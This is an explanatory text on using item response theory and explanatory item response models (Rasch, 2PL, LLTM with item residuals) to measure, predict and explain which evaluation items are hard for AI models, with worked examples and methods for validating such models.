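# Predicting Which Evaluation Items Are Hard for AI Models from the Items' Features

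## What does it mean for an evaluation item to be hard?

An evaluation of an AI system consists of items, which may be questions, coding tasks or harmful requests, and a rule for scoring each response. The share of systems that fail an item ranges from almost none to almost all. Researchers can use item response theory, a family of statistical methods that developed around educational testing in the 1950s and 1960s, to estimate how able each test taker is and how difficult each item is from a record of who succeeded at which items. Explanatory item response models add features of the items, such as the length of a text or the number of steps in a calculation, to estimate how much each feature contributes to difficulty. Psychologists developed these models for human tests. Applied to AI evaluations, they might show which features of a task make language models fail and which kinds of task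 an evaluation leaves out.

The raw material is a response matrix: a table with one row per model, one column per item and a score in each cell, usually 1 for success and 0 for failure. Every AI evaluation ends in such a table, according to Stanford AIMS Lab's *Data*, a chapter of a textbook on AI measurement, though what counts as a row varies. In SWE-bench Verified, which asks for fixes to real problems in software projects, a row is a pairing of a model with a scaffold (the program through which the model searches, uses tools and recovers from errors), and the matrix has 134 rows and 500 columns. In a safety test the columns may be prompts that try to draw out harmful output, with "safe" or "unsafe" in the cells. An invented example:

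| | Item 1: short text | Item 2: long document | Item 3: long document | Item 4: chart | Item 5: chart | Item 6: repository | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 83% |
| Model B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| Model C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 50% |
| Model D | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 33% |

B and C have the same value in the last column, but B answers both questions about long documents and fails both about charts, while C does the reverse. This difference matters a lot to a user with many charts to read.

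Real evaluations produce ties of this sort. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, compared compressed models (versions that take up less memory) with their originals, item by item, in 1,707 pairings of a model and a task. The two versions had exactly the same accuracy in 145 pairings, but in 128 of those they got different items right. Across the 145 ties, the median disagreement was about 7% of items. In the most extreme case, 17% of the items went from right to wrong after compression and another 17% went from wrong to right, but that test had only 198 items, few enough for gains and losses to cancel by chance.

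Models with the same accuracy can also make different kinds of error. In *NIBench* (2026), a benchmark of AI agents on brain-imaging research, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-astra both reached 73.1% accuracy when they had data to judge scientific claims, and each made 29 mistakes. Claude was too certain in 18 of its mistakes and too cautious in 11, while GPT-6-astra was too certain in 7 and too cautious in 22.

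### Ability and difficulty on one scale

The simplest way to turn a response matrix into estimates is the Rasch model, which the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published in 1960. Each test taker has one number, an ability θ, and each item has one number, a difficulty β. The chance of success depends only on the gap between them:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − β)))

In *Descriptive and explanatory item response models*, Wilson and De Boeck compare the test taker to a hurdler and the items to hurdles of various heights. When a hurdle's height equals the hurdler's ability, the chance of clearing it is one half. A model with ability θ = 1.5 has about a 73% chance of success on an item with difficulty β = 0.5, because the gap is 1 and 1/(1 + exp(−1)) ≈ 0.73.

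Ability and difficulty are both measured in logits. A logit is the natural logarithm of the odds. When ability exceeds difficulty by 1 logit, the chance of a correct answer is 73%, or odds of about 2.7 to 1, whose natural logarithm is about 1. A gap of 2 logits gives an 88% chance, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. The scale has no natural zero, because adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty leaves the probabilities unchanged. Researchers therefore set the zero by convention, often at the average item or the average test taker. A difficulty of 0.5 means little without knowing which convention was used, and a model with an ability of 1.8 is not "twice as able" as one with 0.9.

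Under the Rasch model, an average is a fully adequate summary of ability. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models*, another chapter of the same textbook, proves that if responses follow the Rasch model, the number of successes in a test taker's row contains all the row's information about that test taker's ability, regardless of which items the successes were on. Models B and C would therefore get identical estimates. But this holds only if the Rasch model fits. Because it gives each test taker a single ability, it cannot represent a talent for charts, so the difference between B and C has to count as luck. If B kept failing charts over hundreds of items, the sensible conclusion would be that one number cannot describe these models.

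Items also differ in how sharply they separate strong test takers from weak ones. The two-parameter (2PL) model gives each item a discrimination, a, which multiplies the gap:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − β)))

With a = 2, a test taker one logit above the item's difficulty succeeds 88% of the time, and a test taker one logit below it succeeds 12% of the time. With a = 0.5, the figures are 62% and 38%, so success on such an item is weaker evidence of ability. The 2PL ability estimate therefore gives more weight to items that discriminate more sharply. If the chart items in the table discriminated better than the document items, C would receive a higher ability estimate than B for the same number of correct answers. *Position* (2025), a paper on what evaluators mean by capability, uses this possibility to show that accuracy and ability are different quantities.

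A further parameter accounts for guessing. On a multiple-choice question with four options, a test taker who guesses at random is right about a quarter of the time. With that guessing rate, a test taker whose ability θ equals the item's difficulty β has a 62.5% chance of success, instead of the 50% chance they would have without guessing.

### Hard for whom?

If only models A and B had taken the invented test, both chart items would look harder than both document items. With only A and C, the order would flip, even though the items were the same. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) makes the general point that difficulty and ability are defined relative to the population of models and items under study, and are not intrinsic to any one model or item.

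This is in tension with a well-known advantage of the Rasch model. If we subtract a test taker's log-odds of success on one item from their log-odds on another, ability cancels and leaves the difference between the two items' difficulties. In principle, an item's difficulty relative to other items should therefore be the same whether a weak or a strong group takes the test. But as Stanford AIMS Lab stresses, this again requires the model to fit. One set of difficulties has to hold for all the test takers, which is plausible for two classes in the same school year and much less so for schoolchildren and language models.

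Item difficulties can be very stable within one population. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) fits the 2PL model to the answers of 1,000 models on the 14,042 items of MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark. Difficulties estimated from two separate random groups of 500 models correlate at 0.992. But both groups come from the same public leaderboard, and merging closely related models reduces the 1,000 entries to 50 combinations of model family and size. The correlation shows that more models of this sort would give about the same difficulties, but not whether people or a later generation of models would find the same items hard.

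Comparisons with human judgment suggest that the items people consider hard might not be the ones that are hard for models. For mathematics problems, *RIDE* (2025) reports a rank correlation of only 0.34 between difficulties estimated from 35 models' responses and difficulty ratings by people. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) compares the two kinds of difficulty on several datasets and finds little or no positive correlation on most of them. Part of this gap may come from the human measures, since a rating records a person's judgment of a problem rather than whether people fail it. Still, if a benchmark's writers grade its items from "easy" to "expert", the order of difficulty for models may be quite different. Estimating difficulty from AI responses also has problems, one of which is that many of the models resemble one another.

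A definition of difficulty can leave out test takers. *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) derives difficulty directly from the items. This requires items whose difficulty follows from their construction, which is hard to achieve with contracts, photographs or someone's code.

Even a precise estimate of an item's difficulty for exactly the right population doesn't explain why the item is hard. Wilson and De Boeck call the Rasch model "doubly descriptive" because it gives each person a separate ability and each item a separate difficulty without explaining either number. A developer who learned that item 6 lies at 2.4 logits still wouldn't know whether a smaller repository or a clearer bug report would bring it down to 1. The linear logistic test model, the simplest explanatory alternative, replaces the separate item difficulties with a weighted sum of the items' features.

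### The input and the query

A natural first step is to separate features of the input from features of the query. Input-driven difficulty comes from the material supplied with the question, such as a passage, an image or a code repository, or from the language of the prompt. Query-driven difficulty comes from what is asked about that material, including the number of steps needed to reach the answer and the form the answer must take.

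A model might be given a file of 120 customer reviews. The question "What did the ninth reviewer think of the price?" requires it to find one passage. "How many of the reviewers were unhappy?" requires it to judge all 120 and keep count, so the query is much more demanding even though the input is the same. Lengthening the file while keeping the first question would change the input instead. The effects of input and query can be hard to separate in the results, though. *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing* (2026) sorts models' wrong answers on tasks with many instances according to whether the model misjudged single instances, combined correct judgments wrongly, or did both. Above 100 instances, roughly 25% to 45% of failures involved both. The query creates the need to combine judgments, since a question about one review requires no combining, but the number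 of judgments to combine depends on the input.

A chart may be a hard input because twelve lines cross in similar colors, or because the axis is logarithmic and has few labels. A query about which line ends highest requires little work. Asking in which year the gap between two lines shrank fastest requires more, because the model has to read several pairs of values, subtract, and compare the results. Misreading the colors could cause a model to fail both questions, but a model could also fail the second after reading every value correctly.

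A request to fix a bug in a repository, the collection of files that makes up a software project, is harder to divide neatly into input and query. The size of the code and the state of its documentation belong to the input. How much code has to change and how precisely the request describes the bug belong to the query. But the bug is in the code, and the request is to remove it, so a bug spread over five files adds both material to understand and work to do. Whether that extra difficulty belongs to the input or the query depends on how the two are defined.

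Psychometricians have drawn a version of this distinction for decades, usually between stimulus features and question (or task) features. In reading tests, the stimulus is the passage. Schneider, Chen and Heneger, in *Text Complexity Versus Task Complexity*, describe a long-running disagreement over whether these tests measure how hard a passage someone can understand or how hard a question someone can answer about a passage. Their data come from an American state's school test with 1,493 items on 180 passages. Harder passages tended to have harder items, but in the one grade they plot, the items on most passages varied widely in difficulty. All the questions on a passage share its text, so this variation must come from the questions or from how each one relates to the text.

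Shared material also causes a statistical problem. Rasch and 2PL models assume local independence, meaning that once ability is known, success on one item doesn't help predict success on another. Ten questions on one passage can violate this assumption, because misunderstanding the opening can make a reader get several of them wrong. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) recommends treating such a group as one unit, a "testlet". The analysts of the state test assumed independence anyway, which Schneider and colleagues describe as common practice.

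### Measuring, predicting and explaining

Researchers may study item difficulty for different purposes, and succeeding at one does not mean succeeding at the others. One purpose is to measure difficulty, which means estimating β from responses, as the MMLU analysis does. This requires test takers, preferably many, and works only for items they have already attempted. It is often enough for comparing models on an existing benchmark. Measured difficulty can also help predict individual answers. *Beyond Literacy* (2026) uses the Rasch difficulty of questions about data visualizations, along with 21 other features, to predict whether a given person will interpret a visualization correctly.

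Predicting difficulty means estimating an item's β from its content, before anybody has answered it. *Representing Visual Evidence for Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026) tries to do this for items with images. Its targets are Rasch difficulties estimated from students' answers, which run from about −2.9 to 2.0 logits, and it drops any item with fewer than 200 responses so that the targets are reliable. A predictor trained on such targets depends on these earlier measurements and forecasts difficulty for the population they came from, in this case students. It can use any feature that improves the forecast, including a neural network's internal summary of the question that no person could interpret.

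Explaining difficulty is more demanding than predicting it. De Boeck and Wilson (2018), in *Explanatory Response Models*, treat responses as outcomes to be explained by properties of persons, items, and person-item pairs. An explanation requires identifying those properties and how much each contributes. A feature can predict difficulty well without explaining it. If the writers of an exam put the easy questions first, an item's number will predict its difficulty well, but moving the last question to the front will do little to make it easier. Conversely, a second chart in the prompt might reliably add half a logit to an item's difficulty, but that feature alone would still predict difficulty poorly if the items differed by five logits for other reasons.

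## How does an explanatory item response model derive difficulty from features?

In 1973 the psychologist Gerhard Fischer published the linear logistic test model (LLTM). It keeps the Rasch model's formula for the chance of success but computes all the difficulties from a few weights:

β_i = c + Σ_k q_ik η_k

Here i stands for an item and k for a feature. The number q_ik is how much of feature k item i has, η_k is the weight of that feature in logits, and c is a constant that all items share. Researchers set the values of q before they fit the model, and fitting it estimates the weights and the constant.

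The values of q form the Q-matrix, a table with one row per item and one column per feature. In practice, most entries are 0 or 1, showing whether a feature is absent or present. Alexandrowicz (2009) says in *A Note on the Sampling Distribution of the Likelihood Ratio Test* that the entry can be 2 if an item requires the same mental operation twice, but that fractions are hard to defend because a theory rarely gives a reason to enter 0.6 rather than 0.5 or 0.7. Measured quantities, such as document length, don't have this problem.

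Suppose logic puzzles vary in the number of entities to track (the people and objects in the story), the number of intermediate results the solver must carry into a later step, and whether the question contains a negation. In this invented example, the constant is −1, each entity adds 0.4 logits, each carried result adds 1.0, and a negation adds 0.6. The last column gives the chance of success for an AI model with ability 2.0.

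| | Entities | Carried results | Negation | Difficulty | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzle 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | −0.2 | 90% |
| Puzzle 2 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 1.6 | 60% |
| Puzzle 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 2.2 | 45% |
| Puzzle 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 2.2 | 45% |

For puzzle 2 the sum is −1 + 4 × 0.4 + 1 × 1.0 = 1.6. The AI model's ability is 0.4 logits higher, so its probability of answering correctly is 1/(1 + exp(−0.4)), or about 0.60. Puzzles 3 and 4 both have a difficulty of 2.2, but for different reasons, which Rasch difficulties alone would not show. The sum can also be split into an input part, which comes from the entities, and a query part, which comes from the carried results and the negation. In puzzle 3 each part contributes 1.6 logits. In puzzle 4 the input contributes 1.2 and the query 2.0.

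A weight changes the odds of success by the same factor for every test taker and every puzzle. Adding a negation, for example, divides the odds by exp(0.6), or about 1.8. The change in percentage points depends on the starting probability. A negation lowers the chance of success on puzzle 2 from 60% to 45%, but would lower it on puzzle 1 only from 90% to 83%. Weights are also easier to interpret than difficulties. Moving the zero of the scale changes every difficulty and the constant c, but an entity still adds 0.4 logits of difficulty.

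For 200 such puzzles, the Rasch model has to estimate 200 difficulties, while the LLTM estimates only three weights and a constant. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) describes this smaller number of parameters as a great advantage of the LLTM, and describes its own ratings of what AI benchmark items demand as a kind of Q-matrix. It also notes that the LLTM gives each test taker a single ability, however many features the Q-matrix has, so the model cannot produce a profile of strengths and weaknesses.

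### When the data cannot separate the weights

If every puzzle with a carried result also contained a negation, and no other puzzle did, the two columns of the Q-matrix would be identical. The responses would then be enough to estimate the two features' combined effect, 1.6 logits, but not how much each contributes. Weights of 1.0 and 0.6 would fit exactly as well as 1.6 and 0, or 3.0 and −1.4, even with responses from another thousand AI models.

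The feature weights can be determined uniquely only if the Q-matrix has full column rank, which means that no column is a weighted sum of the others. The constant counts as a column of ones. The condition therefore fails if one column marks short texts, another marks long texts, and every text is one or the other, because the two columns add up to the constant. The usual fix is to drop one of them and read the remaining weight as the difference in difficulty between long and short texts.

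There must also be fewer weights than items. Alexandrowicz notes that the LLTM turns back into the Rasch model if every item has its own column. Each column then only identifies its item and doesn't explain why the item is difficult.

Columns can satisfy the rank condition and still be nearly identical. If 95 of 100 puzzles either have both a carried result and a negation or have neither, only the other five can separate the two features' weights, so the estimates of those weights will be very uncertain. In simulations by Alexandrowicz, nearly identical columns usually did little harm to the standard test of whether the LLTM fits. But with one Q-matrix of 12 columns for 16 items, the test rejected a correct model about 10% of the time instead of the intended 5%.

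Two theories can be impossible to tell apart even when the columns are well separated. One psychologist might hold that tracking any entity adds 0.4 logits of difficulty, and that updating an entity that changes during the story adds another 0.5. Another might hold that static and changing entities require different processes, which add 0.4 logits for each static entity and 0.9 for each changing one. Both theories predict the same difficulty for every possible puzzle with these features. *Equivalent MIRID models* (2003) states more generally that different theories may lead to equivalent LLTMs. A good fit is therefore more direct evidence for the predicted difficulties than for a particular account of how the solver works.

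A Q-matrix can meet the rank condition and still contain wrong entries. Bechger, Verhelst and Verstralen (2000), in *Identifiability of Non-Linear Logistic Test Models*, warn that such entries can cause systematic errors in the weights. They study models that estimate some of the entries instead of fixing them in advance. In their example, one mathematics item requires an addition, another a subtraction, and a third both. The difficulty of the third item is a weighted average of the difficulties of its parts, plus a constant for the added difficulty of combining them. This model could suit multi-step AI tasks whose steps evaluators can also test separately. But it multiplies unknown weights by unknown difficulties, which makes it harder to check that the data can determine all of them.

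### Leaving room for what the features miss

The LLTM has no room for exceptions. Two puzzles with the same row in the Q-matrix must have exactly the same difficulty, even if one is about trains and the other about an unfamiliar card game. De Boeck (2008), in *Random Item IRT Models*, calls this unrealistic, because features almost never explain difficulty perfectly. Janssen, Schepers and Peres repaired the problem in 2004 by adding a residual for each item, as in an ordinary regression:

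β_i = c + Σ_k q_ik η_k + ε_i

The residual ε_i comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance σ². Fitting the model estimates σ² along with the weights. The weighted sum now gives the average difficulty of all possible items with those features, and ε_i is the difference between item i's difficulty and that average.

De Boeck demonstrates the difference on a questionnaire about verbal aggression, answered by 316 psychology students. Each of its 24 items describes a frustrating situation and a reaction, such as "A bus fails to stop for me. I would want to curse." The items vary in who is to blame for the situation, whether the reaction is to curse, scold or shout, and whether the person would want to do it or actually do it. Each of the 12 combinations has two items. An item's "difficulty" is how aggressive a person must be before they are more likely than not to agree with it.

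With the residual in the model, actually doing something was 0.71 logits harder than wanting to do it, and situations in which someone else was to blame were 1.05 logits easier. When De Boeck added the features, the unexplained variance in difficulty fell from 1.28 to 0.16, so the features explained 87.5% of the variance.

That is an unusually good result, but the small unexplained variance of 0.16 still matters for single items, because it corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.4 logits. If the logic puzzles had residuals of this size, about 95% of puzzles with four entities and one carried result would have difficulties between 0.8 and 2.4. The AI model with ability 2.0 would have a 77% chance of solving the easiest puzzles in that range and a 40% chance of solving the hardest.

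Leaving out the residual changes the weights very little. In De Boeck's data, the two weights above become 0.68 and −1.03. But the standard errors, which measure how uncertain the weights are, fall from between 0.12 and 0.15 to between 0.05 and 0.06.

The smaller figures are wrong because the plain LLTM treats each of the 316 × 24 = 7,584 responses as separate evidence about the features. If a "doing" item has an odd wording that puts people off, the wording affects all 316 responses to it. More respondents would make the estimate of that item's difficulty more precise, but they wouldn't add any "doing" items. The sample for estimating what "doing" adds to difficulty is therefore the 24 items.

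In De Boeck's study, the weights were so large that the conclusions held after the residual was added. *Evaluating an Automated Number Series Item Generator Using Linear Logistic Test Models* (Loe, Sun and colleagues, 2018), a study of puzzles where the solver finds the next number in a series, had conclusions that did not all hold. One feature was whether the solver has to recognize a single coherent succession of numbers. In the plain LLTM, this feature made items easier, and the effect was statistically significant. Adding the residual changed the estimated weights little, but the effect was no longer significant, so the data were also compatible with no effect.

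Simulations in *Evaluating Testing, Profile Likelihood Confidence Interval Estimation, and Model Comparisons* (Cho, De Boeck and Lee, 2017) show that omitting a residual that exists produces many false discoveries, while including one that doesn't exist makes the analysis only slightly too cautious. There is therefore little reason to use the plain LLTM, which omits the residual, to decide which features matter.

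The residual also helps the model estimate the difficulty of individual items. If only a few test takers have attempted an item, its estimated difficulty stays close to the value its features predict, and it moves away from that value as responses accumulate. *Bayes Nets in Educational Assessment*, which uses the same formula, mentions this as a way to try out new items on fewer people before a test goes into use.

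### Features of test takers, and interactions

De Boeck and Wilson's book *Explanatory Item Response Models* (2004) placed the LLTM in a wider framework. The data are a long list of single responses, and the analysis is a regression that tries to explain each response by properties of the test taker and the item. In their chapter of the book, Wilson and De Boeck distinguish four basic models, according to which side has features:

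| | No item features | Item features |
|---|---|---|
| **No test-taker features** | Rasch model | LLTM |
| **Test-taker features** | Latent regression Rasch model | Doubly explanatory model |

The latent regression model does for ability what the LLTM does for difficulty. For people, the features might be age or schooling. For AI models they might be the amount of computation used in training or whether the model can use tools. A residual covers the part of a test taker's ability that these features don't explain. Putting everything into one equation for test taker p and item i gives:

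log-odds of success = (Σ_j γ_j z_pj + θ_p) − (c + Σ_k q_ik η_k + ε_i) + Σ_l δ_l w_pil

The first bracket is ability. It includes features z with weights γ, and θ_p is now only the part of ability that those features don't explain. The second bracket is difficulty. The last sum contains features w of particular pairs of test takers and items, such as whether an item was published before an AI model's training data ended.

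Statisticians call this a mixed-effects regression because it mixes two kinds of quantity. The weights are fixed effects, which are unknown constants. The residuals θ_p and ε_i are random effects, which means that the model treats them as draws from a normal distribution and estimates the variance of that distribution. De Boeck, Bakker and colleagues (2011), in *The Estimation of Item Response Models with the lmer Function*, show that general-purpose regression software can fit these models. For the logic puzzles, the instruction to the program would be roughly:

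`success ~ entities + carried + negation + (1 | model) + (1 | item)`

The last term is the item residual. Leaving out those few characters gives the plain LLTM, with its misleading standard errors. This software estimates how *easy* a feature makes an item, so its coefficients have the opposite signs from those in the LLTM formula.

Interactions let a feature matter more for some test takers than for others. In the verbal aggression data, De Boeck found that men were more inclined to actually curse and scold than women with the same overall tendency to verbal aggression, and women were more inclined to want to shout. These are examples of differential item functioning (DIF), in which an item's difficulty differs between groups of equal ability. An interaction between gender and behavior describes the pattern across many items with a single weight, whereas a conventional analysis would flag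 the items one by one.

A random-weight version of the LLTM gives each test taker a separate weight for a feature. In the previous section's invented table, models B and C had the same average but failed different kinds of question. With a random weight for charts, they can have equal general ability but different penalties for charts, provided there are enough chart items to estimate the penalties.

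Some item response models, such as the 2PL model, don't fit this framework. The 2PL model multiplies an unknown discrimination by an unknown ability, and De Boeck and colleagues explain that the software they describe cannot estimate such products. Analysts who want discrimination to vary between items need other programs.

The analyst also has to specify how features combine. In the LLTM, a fifth entity adds as much difficulty as the second, and a negation adds as much to a simple puzzle as to a complicated one. Either assumption could easily be false. An analyst who suspects that negations add more difficulty when there are many entities has to add a column with the product of the two features. *Explaining Person-by-Item Responses using Person- and Item-Level Predictors via Random Forests* (Cho, Goodwin and colleagues, 2025) replaces the weighted sum with the predictions of a random forest,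 a machine-learning method that finds curves and interactions automatically, and keeps the random effects for persons and items. A random forest doesn't produce a short list of weights, so working out what it has learned requires additional methods.

### From a theory to a fitted model

Researchers first choose which features to include, ideally based on a theory of how test takers solve the items. Loe and colleagues started from an older psychological account of number series, in which people look for relations between the numbers, find where the pattern repeats, describe the pattern and extend it. They derived five operations from this account. Continuing 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 requires recognizing a succession and a constant rule. In 1, 2, 4, 7, the rule changes because the steps grow. In 1, 2, 2, 4, 3, 6, 4, 8, the solver has to notice two interleaved series.

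They then wrote a program that generates series from 13 templates, each requiring one to three of these operations. They dropped the two easiest templates and took five items from each of the other 11, which gave 55 items.

In AI evaluations, the items usually exist already, and researchers must look for features in them afterwards. They can end up with a long list of whatever is easy to count, such as words, digits and commas, and with enough of these, some will correlate with difficulty by chance. Dunn, Skidmore and Rogers (2026), in *When measurement meets machine learning*, consider the need to define features in advance a practical weakness of explanatory models because it takes a lot of expert work. Defining features in advance also makes chance correlations less likely.

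The next step is to code each item's features in the Q-matrix. A program can count words, but someone has to judge how many results a solver must carry forward, and these judgments may differ from person to person. In *The Computational Assessment Stack*, von Davier (2026) therefore treats each link between an item and a skill as a claim by an expert panel or an AI system that response data may later confirm or contradict.

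Two coders should code the same items independently before the model is fitted. The raw percentage of agreement can mislead when a feature is rare. If each coder marks 10% of the items at random, they would be expected to agree on 82% of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by measuring how far the observed agreement is from chance toward perfect agreement. If the coders agree on 90% of the items, kappa is only (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44. Poor coding usually pulls a feature's weight toward zero, so a feature may seem unimportant only because coders couldn't recognize it. If an AI model does the coding, its codes should be compared with those of human coders, because agreement between two copies of the same model would show very little.

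Once the model is fitted, the residuals show which items' difficulties the features predict poorly. In the study by Loe and colleagues, the predicted difficulties accounted for 69% of the variance in the Rasch difficulties. Items from the same template mostly had similar difficulties, but one was much harder than the others from its template and three were much easier. One possible cause is that the generator did not control which arithmetic operations an item used. In an AI benchmark, a large residual might also come from a wrong answer key or from a question whose answer was in the training data.

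Residual variance can also differ between kinds of item. De Boeck estimated it at 0.21 for items about doing and 0.04 for items about wanting. This might mean that the features miss more of what determines actual behavior, but with 12 items of each kind, the estimates were too uncertain to support that reading.

Looking for something that the items with the largest residuals share is a reasonable way to find candidate features for the Q-matrix. But the improved fit after adding such a feature is not evidence for it, so the feature needs a test on items that were not used to find it.

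### One fit or two stages

The approach so far estimates weights, residuals and abilities together from individual responses. A common alternative is to first estimate each item's difficulty with the Rasch or 2PL model, ignoring the features, and then run an ordinary regression of these difficulties on the features.

The two-stage method can start from published difficulties, and trying another set of features takes seconds. Mistakes in the Q-matrix cannot distort the difficulties, because the first stage doesn't use it. The method also works with the 2PL model. With many test takers, its results are close to those of a joint fit. In De Boeck's data, the Rasch difficulties correlate at 0.94 with the difficulties that the LLTM computes from the features. Squaring this correlation gives about 88% of variance explained, nearly the same as the 87.5% in the joint fit.

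The second stage treats estimated difficulties as exact, which causes problems when there are few test takers. If 20 AI models attempt an item and half of them succeed, the standard error of its difficulty is about 0.45 logits. If 18 of the 20 succeed, it is about 0.75. An ordinary regression weights both items equally and counts their measurement error as variance that the features fail to explain. Adding an error variance of 0.2 to every difficulty in De Boeck's example would lower the share of variance explained from 87.5% to about 76%, even though the features would predict the true difficulties as well as before.

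Items that every model fails or every model solves are a worse problem because they have no finite Rasch estimate. For an item that every model failed, raising the difficulty always improves the fit. Dropping these items removes the hardest ones, which are often the most interesting. Many programs instead pull extreme difficulties toward the average, which gives a usable number but tends to make the second-stage weights too small.

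A joint fit avoids these problems. An item with few responses counts for less, and an item that everyone failed still adds evidence that it is hard. It takes more computation, because the program has to handle random effects for test takers and items at the same time. That seems less of a worry than it once was, since De Boeck got item variances between 1.276 and 1.289 from four different estimation methods. Researchers who prefer two stages can get some of the same benefit by weighting each difficulty estimate according to its standard error and separating measurement error from the residual.

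### Why the number of items sets the limit

Once enough test takers have answered, the uncertainty about a weight depends almost entirely on the items. For a feature present in half of them and unrelated to the other features, the standard error of its weight cannot fall much below 2σ/√I, where σ is the standard deviation of the item residuals and I is the number of items. De Boeck's questionnaire has σ = 0.4 and I = 24, which gives 0.16, close to the 0.15 he reports. With a million students instead of his 316, the standard error would have been about the same.

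In the simulations by Cho, De Boeck and Lee, about 80 items were needed to detect a moderate effect 90% of the time while keeping false positives under control. That assumes the features vary enough across items, and detecting the effect of a rare feature takes many more. Suppose that σ is 1 logit for the 500 coding tasks of SWE-bench Verified. If half the tasks have a feature, the standard error of its estimated effect would be about 0.09 logits. If only 25 tasks have it, the standard error would be about 0.21, and even an effect of 0.4 logits would be barely detectable, at about two standard errors.

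The number of items can also overstate how much evidence there is about the features. Loe and colleagues had 49 items left after removing six that did not fit the Rasch model, but these came from 11 templates, and all items from one template have the same row in the Q-matrix. If a template is harder or easier than its features predict, its items share that deviation, just as all responses to one item share that item's deviation. The effective number of items for estimating feature effects is then somewhere between 11 and 49. The same caution applies to AI benchmarks that turn one problem into dozens of variants by changing names and numbers.

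Estimating interactions between features takes even more items. Ten features have 45 possible pairwise interactions, and two rare features may appear together in only two or three items of an existing benchmark. Testing more AI models is usually a cheaper way to enlarge the response matrix than writing new items, but it only adds responses to the same items. To estimate how a negation affects difficulty when there are many entities to track, somebody has to write more puzzles with many entities, half of them with a negation.

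## How are these models checked, and how well do they explain human tests?

Fitting an LLTM produces weights even if its Q-matrix was filled in at random, so researchers check how well the features account for difficulty. The least demanding checks use the same items that produced the weights. Stricter ones use new items from the same test, and the strictest uses a different test.

### Fit to the original items

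The traditional check is a likelihood-ratio test, which compares the LLTM with the Rasch model. A model's likelihood is the probability it gives to the observed responses at its best-fitting parameter values. The LLTM can never have a higher likelihood than the Rasch model, because the Rasch model can reproduce any set of difficulties that the LLTM produces. The test statistic measures how much worse the LLTM fits:

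LR = 2 × (log-likelihood of the Rasch model − log-likelihood of the LLTM)

If the features determined difficulty exactly, LR would average about the number of parameters that the LLTM saves, which is 196 for the 200 logic puzzles in the previous section. Chance alone would push LR above 230 only about 5% of the time, so a researcher who gets a larger value rejects the LLTM.

Rejecting the LLTM tells us little, though, because real items almost always have the residuals it leaves out, and whether the test rejects it depends as much on the number of test takers as on the quality of the features. With 10,000 test takers, the difficulty estimate for a medium-difficulty item has a standard error of about 0.02 logits, so the test will reject an LLTM whose predictions are typically off by only 0.1 logits. With 20 test takers and few items, it can easily miss errors of 0.3 logits.

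Correlating the predicted difficulties with the Rasch difficulties is usually more useful. A correlation shows whether the two rise and fall together, but not whether the predictions are close to the Rasch values. If three items have Rasch difficulties of −2, 0 and 2 and the model predicts 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, the correlation is a perfect 1, although one prediction is off by almost 3 logits. A rank correlation uses only the order of the items. The right order is enough to pick out the hardest tenth of an item pool, but not to predict how many people will fail those items.

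The share of variance explained, R², also takes the size of the errors into account:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors) / (sum of squared deviations from the average difficulty)

Perfect predictions give an R² of 1, and predicting the average difficulty for every item gives 0. On the items used to fit a regression, R² equals the squared correlation between predicted and actual difficulty. On new items, R² can be lower than the squared correlation, and it is negative if the predictions are less accurate than always guessing the average.

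R² on the items used to fit a model never falls when a researcher adds a feature, even a useless one. With k meaningless features and I items, it averages k/(I − 1), so 20 random features would appear to explain about a third of the variance among 60 items. Real studies can come close to this ratio of features to items. *Text-Based Approaches to Item Difficulty Modeling in Large-Scale Assessments* (Peters, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 37 articles on predicting difficulty from text. The smallest dataset had 14 items, and some of the articles used more than 50 linguistic features. Even with 244 items from the GRE, an American admission test for graduate schools, *The Prediction of GRE Reading Comprehension Item Difficulty for Expository Prose Passages* (Freedle and Kostin, 1992) had only about 80 per question type, because it analyzed three types separately.

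A high R² on the original items is therefore weak evidence, and much of the older literature offers nothing stronger. Schneider and colleagues cite a 2022 review by Ferrara, Steedle and Franz of more than 100 studies of reading tests. The features explained at least half the variance in difficulty in 13 of these studies, but only two of the 13 cross-validated the result.

### New items and other tests

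The remedy is to estimate the weights on some of the items, the training set, and use them to predict the difficulties of the rest. Schneider and colleagues did this ten times with their school reading test, each time training on a random 80% of the items. Their better model explained on average 40% of the variance in the training items and 37% in the held-out items. The drop was small because they had almost 1,200 training items for 20 predictors.

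Related items should stay on the same side of the train-test split. If only some of a passage's questions are in the training set, a flexible model can learn that the passage is hard and then seem to predict the difficulty of the held-out questions from their content. Netík and Martinková (2026), in *Response-free item difficulty modelling for multiple-choice items with fine-tuned transformers*, avoided this by keeping each passage and all its questions on one side.

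The most common measure of error on held-out items is the root mean square error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared error. It is in the units of the difficulty scale, so it is hard to interpret without a baseline. The usual baseline predicts the average training difficulty for every item, so its RMSE is about the standard deviation of the held-out difficulties. *Prediction of Item Difficulty for Reading Comprehension Items* reports an RMSE of 0.52 for school reading tests from New York and Texas. That would be an R² of about 73% if the difficulties had a standard deviation of 1, but only 25% if the standard deviation were 0.6.

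Predictive accuracy also has an upper bound, because no feature can predict the measurement error in the estimated difficulties. If those estimates have a standard deviation of 1 logit and a standard error of 0.3, even perfect predictions of the true difficulties would reach an R² of only about 0.91.

Studies that predict single responses instead of difficulties often report the AUC, which is the chance that a predictor ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure. An AUC of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The baseline should use each test taker's ability but no information about the items. Its AUC can be well above 0.5, so only an improvement over it is evidence for the item features. The upper bound is below 1 because responses are partly random. For example, if half of all responses had a 73% chance of success and the other half a 27% chance, a predictor that used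 these exact chances would have an AUC of only 0.73.

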